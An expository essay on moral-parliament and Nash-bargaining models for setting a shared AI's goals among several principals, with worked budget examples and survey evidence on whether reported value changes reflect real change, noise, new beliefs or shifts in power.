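# Updating moral-parliament weights and negotiated AI targets when principals' values change

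## The moral parliament and the negotiated target

A negotiated target is the goal that several parties have agreed a shared AI system should pursue, together with the weights used to settle their disagreements. The parties, called the AI's principals, are the people, organisations or states on whose behalf it acts. Principals may disagree with one another and also be unsure of their own values. One philosophical model of that uncertainty is the moral parliament, in which moral views hold seats in proportion to someone's confidence in them, and delegates for each view bargain and vote on what to do. Together, the two ideas can give an AI a definite goal when the agreement is made, but they offer much less guidance if a principal reconsiders its values while the AI is still operating.

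### One AI, several principals

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes two cases. In one, two nations, allies or adversaries, must decide whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI system together. In the other, a couple buys a household robot and then gives it conflicting commands. Either pair could get separate machines instead, but the couple's robots might then conflict, and the nations might enter an arms race that leaves each less time to make its system safe. The parties will therefore share an AI only if each prefers its terms to going alone.

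Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, set out the same problem for any agent that follows a policy (a rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed), whether a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI. They look for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would serve one principal better without serving another worse. The economist John Harsanyi's classic method represents each principal's preferences as a utility function u, which scores every outcome, multiplies each score by a fixed weight b, and has the agent maximise the total b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ and so on. Critch and Russell report his theorem as showing that, when the principals have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises such a sum.

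Critch and Russell prove that fixed weights do not in general give a Pareto-optimal policy when principals start out with different beliefs, and that each principal's weight should instead rise or fall with how well its beliefs predict what the agent observes. So there can be good reason to change the weights even when nobody's values have changed.

An AI can also simulate the negotiation. One of the prompts in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) instructs a language model to list everyone with a stake in a situation, list possible ways to handle it, and work out what these people would agree to if they negotiated as rational actors seeking mutual benefit. The model must then treat the result as the moral answer, whatever else it has learned about morality. An important difference from a negotiated target is that nobody in this simulation has agreed to anything,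 whereas principals who have signed an agreement can complain when someone alters it.

### Bostrom's parliament

The moral parliament was originally meant to help one person who does not know which moral theory is true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, date the idea to 2006, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it. He then developed it with Ord, and Bostrom (2009) gave the first public sketch in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*. The person assigns each moral theory a probability, and each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to that probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

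His example gives 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of happiness, and 90% to egoism. The parliament would mostly choose selfish actions, but the egoist delegates would give way on the few issues that matter most to the utilitarian delegates. A person with these weights might donate part of their income to research on threats to human survival and otherwise live for themselves.

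Under simple majority voting, the delegates of a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else. Bostrom proposes deceiving the delegates into believing that an action's chance of being taken equals its share of the votes, which gives even a large bloc a reason to make concessions to a small one. In fact the parliament always takes the action with the most votes, so the outcome isn't left to chance. Bostrom called the model a rather under-specified metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

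Newberry and Ord call the voting rule proportional chances voting and try it on the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She gives 40% credence to a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a flat prohibition on pork. If she followed her favourite theory, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order linguine with clams, because theories with 50% of her credence permit it. In the parliament, 60 of 100 delegates firmly oppose the pie, 10 firmly oppose the clams, and none strongly objects to the lentil curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win. They admit that this is a reasonable guess and that the example lacks the structure for a formal verdict.

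Newberry and Ord acknowledge that, with three equally weighted theories and certain rankings, the parliament prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Making more decisions together reduces the problem, but only a single decision covering a whole life would remove it, and that would be far too complex to work out. A more relevant limitation for anyone who wants to run an AI on such a model is that Newberry and Ord take the credences as given. They do not address when to hold "moral elections", and they leave open when a parliament should repeal an earlier policy. Delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, and such a deal could remain in force after the credences that determined their seats have changed.

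### Bargaining in place of voting

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and treat the theories purely as bargainers. This lets them borrow a formula from economics, the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. Among the options that leave no party worse off than it would be without a deal, it selects the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^b₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^b₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^bₙ

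where u is a party's utility from the option, d is its disagreement payoff (what it gets if the talks fail) and b is its weight. That is, multiply together each party's gain over disagreement, raised to the power of its weight, and choose the option with the largest product. John Nash's original version has no exponents, which amounts to equal weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt need unequal ones, because their parties are moral theories and the weights are someone's credences in them.

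Two properties make the formula attractive. Doubling a party's gain multiplies the product by 2^b whatever the units, so nobody has to decide how a unit of utilitarian value compares with a unit of value on a rival theory. Splitting a theory into two identical copies, each with half the credence, also changes nothing, because x^a × x^b = x^(a+b). The product falls to zero if any party gains nothing, which favours options that give every party some gain.

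This pull has awkward effects. Suppose a donor with credence p in a poverty-first theory and 1 − p in an animals-first theory has a fixed sum to give, and each theory values every extra dollar for its own cause equally. If each theory's disagreement payoff is the worst it could get, the formula splits the money in proportion to the credences. But it ranks this split equally with a lottery that sends the whole sum to poverty with probability p and to animals otherwise, and most people who like to split their donations would not be happy to leave the outcome to chance.

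The result also depends on how many issues are settled in one bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who splits her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a budget on local homeless people or on reducing the risk of extinction. If she treats these as two separate problems, under the formula she tosses a coin for each. If she treats them as one problem, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, so each theory prevails on the issue that matters more by its standards. Principals who share an AI must also choose between one comprehensive bargain and a series of small ones, and they can expect different results.

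Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared their bargaining approach with its most popular rival, maximising expected choiceworthiness, which scores each option by averaging the theories' own scores, weighted by credence in each theory. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining the weaker of the two. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2024), they call it an open question which is better.

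### One divided mind or several parties

The same arithmetic works for one agent who is unsure of its morals and for several principals who disagree, although the two situations are quite different. In Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, a simulation for charitable donors, seats can represent either one donor's credences or the spread of opinion within an organisation.

The disagreement payoff, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, shows this most clearly. If two nations fail to agree on a shared AI, each will do something else, and what each would then get is a fact about the world, even if it is disputed. This payoff also reflects a principal's power, as distinct from what it wants. There is no such fact for moral theories inside one person's head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several stand-ins, including the worst available result for each theory, a lottery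 in which each theory gets its way with probability equal to its credence, and a fixed reference point such as doing nothing. They choose among these stand-ins by asking which gives sensible advice.

In the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves points to another difference. If a person has some credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally, that theory can never gain anything, and the formula yields almost no guidance. This would hardly matter between real parties, since someone with nothing to gain has no reason to negotiate, but a morally uncertain person still has to act.

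When one person's credences shift, the seats in their moral parliament can shift to match, and nobody else has grounds to object. But if several principals negotiated the AI's target, a change in one principal's values may lead the AI to do more or less of what the others bargained for.

### Three bodies and a budget of 100

A small example combines both uses. Three membership bodies, A, B and C, share an AI that spends a budget of 100 on their behalf. Their bargaining weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each body is uncertain whether to accept a health-first view, on which the money should go to human health, or a wildlife-first view. Their moral credences in the health-first view (their confidence in it, from 0 to 1) are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the rest of each body's credence is in the wildlife-first view.

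The delegate seats of a view in the joint parliament are the sum, over the principals, of bargaining weight times credence.

| Body | Weight | Credence in health-first | Seats for health | Seats for wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The example needs utilities to turn seats into spending. Let h be the money for health and w the money for wildlife. A body with credence c in the health-first view has the Cobb-Douglas utility function h^c × w^(1−c). Each extra unit of money for a purpose adds less utility than the one before, a body that cares about both purposes gets zero utility if either goes unfunded, and a body spending alone would put the share c into health. The Nash formula gives the same function inside a single body when the two views are the parties, their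 credences are the exponents and the disagreement payoff is zero.

Assume too that without an agreement the AI does nothing and every body's payoff is zero. The Nash product is then

(h^0.8 × w^0.2)^0.5 × (h^0.5 × w^0.5)^0.3 × (h^0.1 × w^0.9)^0.2

Multiplying out and collecting the exponents gives h^0.57 × w^0.43, whose exponents are the seats in the table. Since w = 100 − h, the AI maximises h^0.57 × (100 − h)^0.43. The maximum is where 0.57/h = 0.43/(100 − h), which gives h = 57, so the AI spends 57 on health and 43 on wildlife.

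The match between seats and spending depends on the assumptions. If the utilities are weighted sums, c × h + (1 − c) × w, Harsanyi's sum comes to 0.57h + 0.43w, and the AI would put all 100 into health. Rethink Priorities found a similar contrast when it filled a parliament using a survey of effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can. Maximising expected choiceworthiness put the money into shrimp welfare and AI projects, while Nash bargaining spread it widely.

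Proportional splitting also has defenders. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of their resources as it recommends, and note that philanthropists already give away billions on something like this principle. They also show that it can fail when theories conflict. If half a budget went to raising the birth rate and half to lowering it, the two would cancel out, although both sides would rather have bought bed nets against malaria. Likewise, the 57–43 split makes sense only if the AI does not use its health money to drain the wetlands that its wildlife money restores.

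Spending does not always follow seats, either. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, two theories each have a favourite option, worth 1 to that theory and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. The Nash solution picks the compromise for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7. If the three bodies had such a compromise before them, health's share of the seats could fall from 0.57 to 0.47 without changing what the AI does.

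Suppose the AI has a plain budget to divide, and A's members think again and lower their credence in the health-first view from 0.8 to 0.6. A's contribution to the health seats falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the total falls to 0.47, and the formula gives 47 to health and 53 to wildlife. C gains a good deal, with its utility rising from about 44 to 52, and B gains almost nothing. A loses even by its new values, because on its own it would now choose 60–40, which is closer to the old split than to the new one. Although A changed its own mind and all three accepted the formula, A may well prefer that the AI ignore the change. Should the AI now split the budget 47 to 53?

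## Telling a change of values from a change of belief, power or noise

Whether the seats should move depends first on why A is asking for something different. The example so far assumes that A's members have reconsidered their morals, as A claims. But a body may also ask for a new split because it has learned a fact or gained leverage over the others, or because its members answered a questionnaire carelessly. In some of these cases the seats should not move.

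### Five cases, one budget

A principal's values change when it starts or stops wanting something for its own sake. Suppose B's members decide that endangered languages matter in themselves. Neither the health-first nor the wildlife-first view covers languages, so the parliament gains a delegation and B's utility function gains a third purpose. If k is the money spent on languages, the function becomes h^0.4 × w^0.4 × k^0.2. The Nash product is then h^0.54 × w^0.40 × k^0.06, and the AI would spend 54 on health, 40 on wildlife and 6 on languages.

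A principal's moral credence changes when its confidence shifts between views on an unchanged list. A's drop from 0.8 to 0.6, which cut health's money from 57 to 47, is an example. The line between this and a change of values depends partly on how the views are listed, since B could claim that a languages-first view was always on its list with a credence of zero, and the arithmetic would be the same. But A and C agreed to bargain over two views, so they have stronger grounds to object to a third than to a shift between the two they accepted.

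A change of factual belief can look exactly like a change of credence. Suppose A's credence in the health-first view is still 0.8, but A's members become convinced that restored wetlands reduce disease, so that a unit spent on wildlife does half as much for human health as a unit spent on health directly. A's utility is now (h + 0.5w)^0.8 × w^0.2, and on its own A would choose 60 for health and 40 for wildlife. It would choose the same split if its credence had dropped to 0.6 and it had learned nothing about wetlands.

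The right responses differ greatly, however. If B and C accept the finding too, the seats stay at 0.57 and 0.43, but the best plan moves to 14 for health and 86 for wildlife. Human health does as well as before, because 14 plus half of 86 is 57, and wildlife gets twice as much. An AI that mistook the new belief for a new credence would spend 47 on health and 53 on wildlife, and miss most of the gain to wildlife. If B and C doubt the finding, the three bodies disagree about a fact, and Critch and Russell's rule would shift weight over time towards whichever body's beliefs predict better.

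Some new facts don't change the split. If everyone learns that health programmes save half as many lives per unit as they had thought, the Nash product shrinks by a constant factor and the AI still spends 57 and 43. This holds because the utilities are Cobb-Douglas, and with other utility functions the split could change.

Power is what a principal could obtain without the agreement or by threatening to leave it. Suppose C acquires a capable AI of its own and can now credibly threaten to leave. The three bodies renegotiate their weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, without changing any credence. Health's seats become 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.50, so the AI splits the budget evenly, although none of the bodies wants anything different. The same split would follow under the old weights if A's credence had fallen to 0.66, so nobody could infer the cause from the spending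 alone.

Finally, A's answers may vary even though nothing has changed. Suppose A polls its members every year and the result varies between 0.7 and 0.9 while the true figure stays at 0.8. An AI that tracked every poll would move health's money between 52 and 62 for no good reason. The amount of noise depends on how many people answer. In a random poll of 1,000 members, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If a board of nine sets the figure by a show of hands, one director voting differently on a bad day moves it by 11 points and health's money by more than 5.

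### What to record at signing

The final split mixes what the principals want, how sure they are of their moral views, what they believe about the world and how much each of them counts. Principals who recorded only "57 to 43" could not later work out which of these had moved. They should therefore keep four entries apart, which in the example would look like this:

- Values: health and wildlife are the only purposes any body wants for its own sake, and each body's utility function has the form h^c × w^(1−c).
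- Moral credences: 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 in the health-first view, with the exact questions, who answered them, when, and in what circumstances.
- Factual assumptions: money for wildlife does nothing for human health, and the reverse.
- Weights: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with the reasons for them, including what each body could have obtained alone.

With this record, the other bodies can separate most of the cases by asking a few questions. To tell a change of belief from a change of credence, they can ask A to divide the 100 as if wetlands did nothing for human health, which everyone assumed at signing. If A goes back to 80–20, its new belief explains the request, but if it still chooses 60–40, its credence has changed. The same test works for facts that bear on morality itself. For example, A's members might give wildlife more weight because they have learned that fish feel pain. If they would change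 back on learning otherwise, the first thing to examine is the evidence about fish.

To tell a change in power from a change in values, the others can ask A how it would divide money that was entirely its own. Leverage doesn't affect that answer, so if only A's leverage has changed, A should give the same figure it gave at signing. The others can also check whether A's outside options have changed. Noise takes longer to detect because they have to ask the same questions again. All of these tests assume honest answers, but a body may overstate or hide a change to win more of the budget. The tests also cannot show whether the AI itself caused a genuine change.

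### How often people contradict themselves

The most direct evidence on unsteady moral answers comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including child dependants, the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, drinking habits and past violent crimes. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions of 60 choices each, usually about two days apart, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

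Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' positions on the screen so that participants would not remember the pairs. In two of the pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

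On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the features were evenly balanced. Instability was also higher among people who weighed many features and, to a lesser extent, among those who took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is more than random noise, since it increased with how hard people found the choice. The figures show roughly how much the answers of principals who share an AI might move when their values haven't changed. The design is also worth copying, by having A's members answer the same questions twice on the same day. The differences between the two sets of answers would give A's own level of noise, and a reported change should be clearly larger than that before anyone acts on it.

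The researchers also looked for changes in the rule behind people's answers, which they call model instability. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions picked the same patient in 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. A model fitted to only 60 answers is imprecise, so some disagreement between sessions would appear even if a person's rule stayed fixed. But that error should not grow with time, so the trend is weak evidence that people's rules changed.

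To see how people differed, Keswani and colleagues divided them at the median on both measures. This left 147 people with steady answers and steady models, 153 who were unsteady on both, 49 with steady answers but shifting models, and 55 with the reverse. (A median split always puts about half the sample on the unsteady side, so these numbers do not show how common instability is.)

People with steady answers tended to simplify their rule over the sessions, relying more on the feature they cared about most. The 55 with unsteady answers but steady models used many features throughout and hardly changed how they weighed them. The 153 who were unsteady on both measures also used many features, but their weights shifted a great deal between sessions, and they answered faster than the 55. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the 153 may have treated each pair as a new problem or answered partly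 at random.

Neither pattern is enough to determine what an AI should do. People may have simplified their rule because they were tired, in which case an AI should probably keep to their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what they really thought, in which case the later answers are the better guide. The choices look the same either way. Likewise, people who keep changing their weights may not have formed a view yet, or may think every case deserves fresh deliberation. The researchers call this a fundamental limit of learning preferences from choices and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Reasons need checking too, because among participants who finished all five sessions, those with the steadiest answers seemed to name more features as important than their choices reflected.

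The instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a model on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unsteady on both measures than for people steady on both. When they trained a single language model, GPT-2, on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was 5 points. For the unsteady group, models trained on one session also became less accurate as people made more choices, in three tests out of four. An AI that learned A's values only once, at signing, would therefore serve A's least settled members worst.

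The study lasted at most two weeks, and its participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices. Most recruits did not complete three valid sessions, and those who did may be more careful than average. The study is good evidence about noise over days, but an agreement about a shared AI could run for years.

### Whether a change lasts

Sociologists have studied longer periods with panel surveys, which put the same questions to the same people at intervals. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed people three times over four years. Their method rests on how well the first two answers, y₁ and y₂, predict the third:

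E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant, β measures how predictable people are overall, and φ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. If people's answers vary around settled views, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If their views change permanently, the second answer is more informative and φ rises towards 1.

For most questions φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. One question, for example, asked whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would give the new answer again at the third interview. In fact 147 did, about 18 more, so there is evidence of lasting change in under 1% of the sample. The figure was also below 1% on most other questions, and it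 never exceeded 5%. Lasting change was more common on gay rights, a prominent political issue at the time, and on some questions it was concentrated among people under 30.

In a follow-up using a different statistical method, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) treated each question in each panel as its own data set, 536 in all. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of them and a model of lasting change in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Vaisey and Kiley advise assuming that a changed answer will not be permanent, and note that it takes at least three interviews to tell the two patterns apart. Principals who measure their credences only at signing and when someone reports a change therefore need at least one more measurement.

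Longer panels show a little more lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels from five countries and found strong support for the view that adults keep changing in lasting ways. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) reports that 297 of Lersch's 428 questions showed some lasting change, with an average shift of about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

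Edelmann and colleagues then measured how much such change contributed to the variation in answers to 609 questions in seven panels. Lasting change within persons typically accounted for 3 to 8% of the variation, and temporary fluctuation and error for 22 to 37%. Excluding fluctuation and error, the median share of lasting change was 9.4%, and stable differences between people accounted for the rest.

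It is less certain how far this carries over to a shared AI. These surveys measure opinions on matters like abortion and government spending, not credences in moral theories. A principal that formally notifies the others of a change has also presumably deliberated more than a random respondent who ticks a different box, so the survey averages probably understate the chance that its change will last. Still, the evidence seems to me strong enough that whoever claims a change is permanent should bear the burden of proof, at least until a third measurement.

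The panels also show how a change in the world can look like a change of mind. The United States changed presidents between the first two interviews of the 2008–2012 panel, so people were then judging a different administration. Kiley and Vaisey call this a changing referent. In that panel, confidence in the people running the executive branch had a φ of 0.95, which looks like large-scale, lasting change. In the 2010–2014 panel, which fell entirely within Barack Obama's presidency, φ was 0.57. A's credence could appear to drop in the same way if "health programmes" meant vaccination at signing and later came to mean cosmetic surgery, which is a good reason to record what each question referred to.

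An organisation's values can also change without any member changing their mind. Kiley and Vaisey read their results as broad support for theories in which culture shifts mainly as new generations replace old ones, and organisations replace their members too. Suppose A's credence is the share of its members who favour the health-first view. If a representative third of the members are replaced by newcomers, 20% of whom favour that view, the share falls from 0.8 to 0.6. By the tests above, A's credence has changed, and it will probably stay changed, even though every remaining member is as sure as before.

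### Credences that vary with the situation

A principal may also give different answers because its credences vary with the circumstances. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, build a formal model in which confidence in a moral theory can differ from one action to another. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. The people it serves give utilitarianism a credence of 0.6 and deontology, the ethics of rules and duties, a credence of 0.4.

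The robot has little time or computing power to forecast how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian case for saving the insulin is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil give that judgement a reliability factor of 0.1 and leave the deontological one at 1. Multiplying the factors by the credences gives 0.06 and 0.4, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. For saving the patient, where the consequences are clear, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who saw only the insulin figures would conclude that the population had largely abandoned utilitarianism, when its views had not changed.

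Szabo and Modgil name other factors that could matter, including uncertainty about distant consequences and situations that existing rules did not foresee. They have no data on how people adjust their credences, and they do not claim that people should use this formula. Their method can also choose an action that every theory ranks lower, which principals might reject. In a variant of the example, both theories rank saving the insulin above saving the patient, with scores of 1 against 0 on one theory and 4 against 3 on the other. Because the adjusted credences differ between the two actions, the weighted averages are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient. They regard this as a harmless relative of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. It looks less harmless if the theories stand for separate principals,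 since the AI would then override a preference they all share.

The principals can avoid that problem and still allow for context. If A gives 0.8 during an epidemic and 0.6 in a quiet year, the others can ask it in the quiet year what it would give in an epidemic. If A says 0.8 again, it has one stable rule whose result depends on circumstances, and the record should contain that rule.

### Matching signs to causes

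| What the other bodies observe | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A wants money for a purpose absent from the signed list, and still wants it months later | Changed values | Negotiate whether to admit a new delegation |
| A chooses 60–40 even on the factual assumptions made at signing, and repeats this at a third measurement | Changed moral credence | Work out the new seats and put them to the other bodies |
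| A returns to 80–20 on the old factual assumptions | Changed factual belief | Check the evidence, then revise the spending plan with the same seats |
| A would divide its own money as before, but its outside options have changed | Changed power | Leave the credences alone and treat any request as one to renegotiate weights |
| A's answers differ on the same day, or drift back by the third measurement | Inconsistency | Keep the seats and average several answers |
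| A's answers differ between situations but return when it imagines the original one | Credence that depends on context | Record a credence for each kind of situation |

Several causes can operate at once, and their effects do not simply add up. Suppose A's credence falls to 0.6 in the same year that the weights move to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The change of credence alone would cut health's money by 10 units and the change of power alone would cut it by 7, but together they would cut it by 15, from 57 to 42. The total is 2 units less than the sum because A's change of credence has less effect once A's weight has fallen. If the agreement treats changes of values and changes of power differently, the three bodies will need a rule for assigning those 2 units, and they will find it easier to agree on one before anybody knows whom it favours.

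## Adjusting delegate seats when moral credences change

If a person gives a moral view half the seats in her parliament because she is 50% confident in it, she has reason to take some away when her confidence drops. Otherwise a view she has largely stopped believing would still shape her decisions. The model therefore seems to call for tracking, in which seats follow her current credences.

Keeping seats in line with current credences is simple if each decision is treated separately. In Newberry and Ord's version, the parliament in effect forms anew for each choice, so its seats are always up to date. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining formula can be rerun just as easily, with the new credences as exponents. But delegates who meet for only one decision cannot concede something today in return for a concession next year, even when both sides would gain. A single bargain over the person's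 whole future would allow such exchanges, but her credences on the day of the bargain would then govern choices she makes long after changing her mind. The delegates could agree in advance what to do under each possible change of credence, but they would need a probability for each one.

### Deals that outlast the credences behind them

In *Wheeling and dealing*, a report for the Happier Lives Institute, Plant (2022) imagines a person who divides her money and time among internal agents, one for each moral view, in proportion to her credences. She wants to eat factory-farmed meat for dinner, but she has 40% credence in a view on which this is seriously wrong and 60% in a view that permits either the meat or a salad. The agent for the 60% view could insist on the meat, but Plant expects it to give way and ask for something later, such as more charity work. The other agent owns a share of her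 future resources and could refuse to cooperate when it matters more.

Plant does not discuss what happens if her credences change before the charity work is due. If her confidence in the 60% view has collapsed by then, tracking would cancel most of what she owes it. If its agents had expected that, they would have insisted on the meat.

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a working paper from a 2022 fellowship at the same institute, Lloyd treats moral views as owners of property. Each view owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it, and its delegates can spend that share, trade it or sign contracts about it.

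In one of Lloyd's examples, a person has 100 units to spend now on D or E, and will have another 100 later to spend on E or F. She has 50% credence in each of two theories, T₁ and T₂. A unit spent on D is worth 10 on T₁ and 1 on T₂, a unit spent on E is worth 2 on both, and a unit spent on F is worth 1 on T₁ and 10 on T₂. If each theory's delegates spend half of each budget as they like, the result is worth 750 on each theory. If T₂'s delegates instead buy D now and T₁'s delegates buy F later, all of the first 100 goes to D and all of the second to F, and the result is worth 1,100 on each theory.

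Suppose that after the first 100 has been spent on D, the person's credence in T₂ drops to 10%. If she keeps the deal, she will spend all of the second 100 on F for the sake of a theory she has almost given up. If she instead just follows her new credences, T₂'s delegates will have 10 units for F, and T₁'s will put 90 into E. T₂'s delegates will then have made a sacrifice and got almost nothing back, so the total will be worth 380 by T₂'s standards, compared with 430 if they had never traded.

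### Wei Dai's puzzle

Delegates can also trade influence across situations that may never arise. The computer engineer and essayist Wei Dai posed a puzzle about such trades, which affects any model in which delegates can exchange votes, money or power. Suppose a person divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and egoism, and doesn't know whether the universe could support an enormous number of future lives or a vastly larger one. The utilitarian delegates think far more is at stake in the larger universe, so they offer to give up their influence in the smaller one in return for more influence in the larger. The egoist delegates accept because they have about as much to gain either way.

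Now suppose she learns that she lives in the smaller universe. Under the deal, she should act as an egoist, although half her credence is still in utilitarianism and the smaller universe could still hold an enormous number of lives. She has learned a fact that the delegates had bet on, but her moral views have not changed.

Lloyd objects that such a person would be ruled by "the dead hand of her past evidence". He illustrates this with a second example. A person has 100 units to spend now on G or H, and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later to spend on I or J. She again has 50% credence in each theory, and a unit of each good has the following value under each theory.

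| | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | −16 |
| T₂ | 1 | 2 | −6 | 1 |

The second 100 units are bad by T₁'s standards, because T₂'s delegates would spend half of them on J. With no deal, the expected value of the whole sequence is 0 by T₁'s standards and 100 by T₂'s. Lloyd finds that T₁'s delegates would spend their first 50 units on H, as T₂'s delegates want, in return for a promise to move 25.21 of T₂'s later 50 units from J to I. This partly insures T₁'s delegates against the later spending on J, and the expected values rise to 35.71 and 114.71.

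Lloyd uses a rule called Position Maximin, instead of the Nash formula, to choose among the possible deals. The rule covers only Pareto-optimal deals that no party would reject in favour of no deal. A deal's score for each party is the fraction of these deals that the party likes no better than this one, and the rule picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. When two parties are bargaining over a single quantity, the chosen deal is the midpoint of the acceptable range. Here the acceptable totals for I run from 64.71 to 85.71, so the midpoint is 75.21.

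### Contracts rewritten with today's evidence

If the second 100 does arrive, the original contract requires the person to buy 75.21 units of I and 24.79 of J. Lloyd thinks she should instead ask what the delegates would have agreed at the start if she had known then that the money was coming. T₂'s delegates would have conceded much less, so she would buy 55.04 units of I and 44.96 of J. In Dai's puzzle, the same approach removes the egoists' windfall, because the utilitarian delegates would never have given up their influence in the smaller universe if they had known it was the real one.

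Lloyd extends the remedy to changes in moral credence by having the person act as if she had always had her present credences and evidence. To make today's choice, she reconstructs every choice she has faced so far. In each one, she gives every view the share of resources that today's credences would have given it, and gives its delegates the evidence she has today. She then works out what contracts the delegates would have made and carries out the part that concerns today.

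This gives a definite answer in the example with D, E and F, where credence in T₂ fell to 10%. In the reconstruction, T₂'s delegates own only 10 of the 100 units in each period. T₁'s delegates would still have been keen to trade, because by T₁'s standards moving those 10 units from E to D gains 80, while each unit later moved from E to F loses only 1. The acceptable amounts of F range from 11.25 to 90, with a midpoint of about 51.

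| What the person does with the second 100 | Spent on E | Spent on F |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original deal | 0 | 100 |
| Gives each theory its current share and ignores the deal | 90 | 10 |
| Follows Lloyd's remedy | 49 | 51 |

The result is a compromise, but it does not reflect what T₂'s delegates gave up. They spent 50 units on D but get credit for only 10 in the reconstruction. The remedy also requires a full history of past choices, which must be reconstructed again whenever a credence changes. Lloyd acknowledges that his theory is complicated but replies that the best rival theories are too. He leaves it to future research to find a simpler procedure, which an AI making thousands of decisions a day would need.

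### What happens to insurance

The remedy also undermines the insurance that made the deal in Lloyd's second example worthwhile. T₁'s delegates fulfilled their whole side of the deal by spending 50 units on H. When the event they insured against occurs, T₂'s delegates owe them 5.04 units instead of the promised 25.21, because the same contribution secures only a fifth as much cover against a certainty as against a one-in-five risk.

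If T₁'s delegates foresaw this, they would expect −32.9 from the deal, compared with 0 from no deal. They would do better to refuse the deal and spend their first 50 on G. But Lloyd's rule does not depend on what the person actually bought earlier, so the later split would still be 55.04 to 44.96. The expected values would then be 17.1 for T₁ and 92.9 for T₂, both lower than if the delegates had made and kept the original contract.

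Lloyd's model rules out this refusal, because its delegates believe that the person will strictly enforce any contract about later choices. That belief is false, since a new model with new contracts replaces the old one when a later choice arrives. Bostrom's parliament also relied on deceiving its delegates. The deception does little harm when the delegates are only a device for working out what one person should do, because nobody loses anything.

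The reconstructed contract still binds the person in one respect, since in the example with D, E and F it requires her to spend 51 units on F when current shares alone would give it 10. But no delegate can hold her to the terms the delegates originally agreed, because those terms can change with any new fact or shift in her credences. Separate principals would accept this less readily. If body C has actually paid body A a premium, and A then says it would have charged more had it known what was coming, C will reasonably call that a default.

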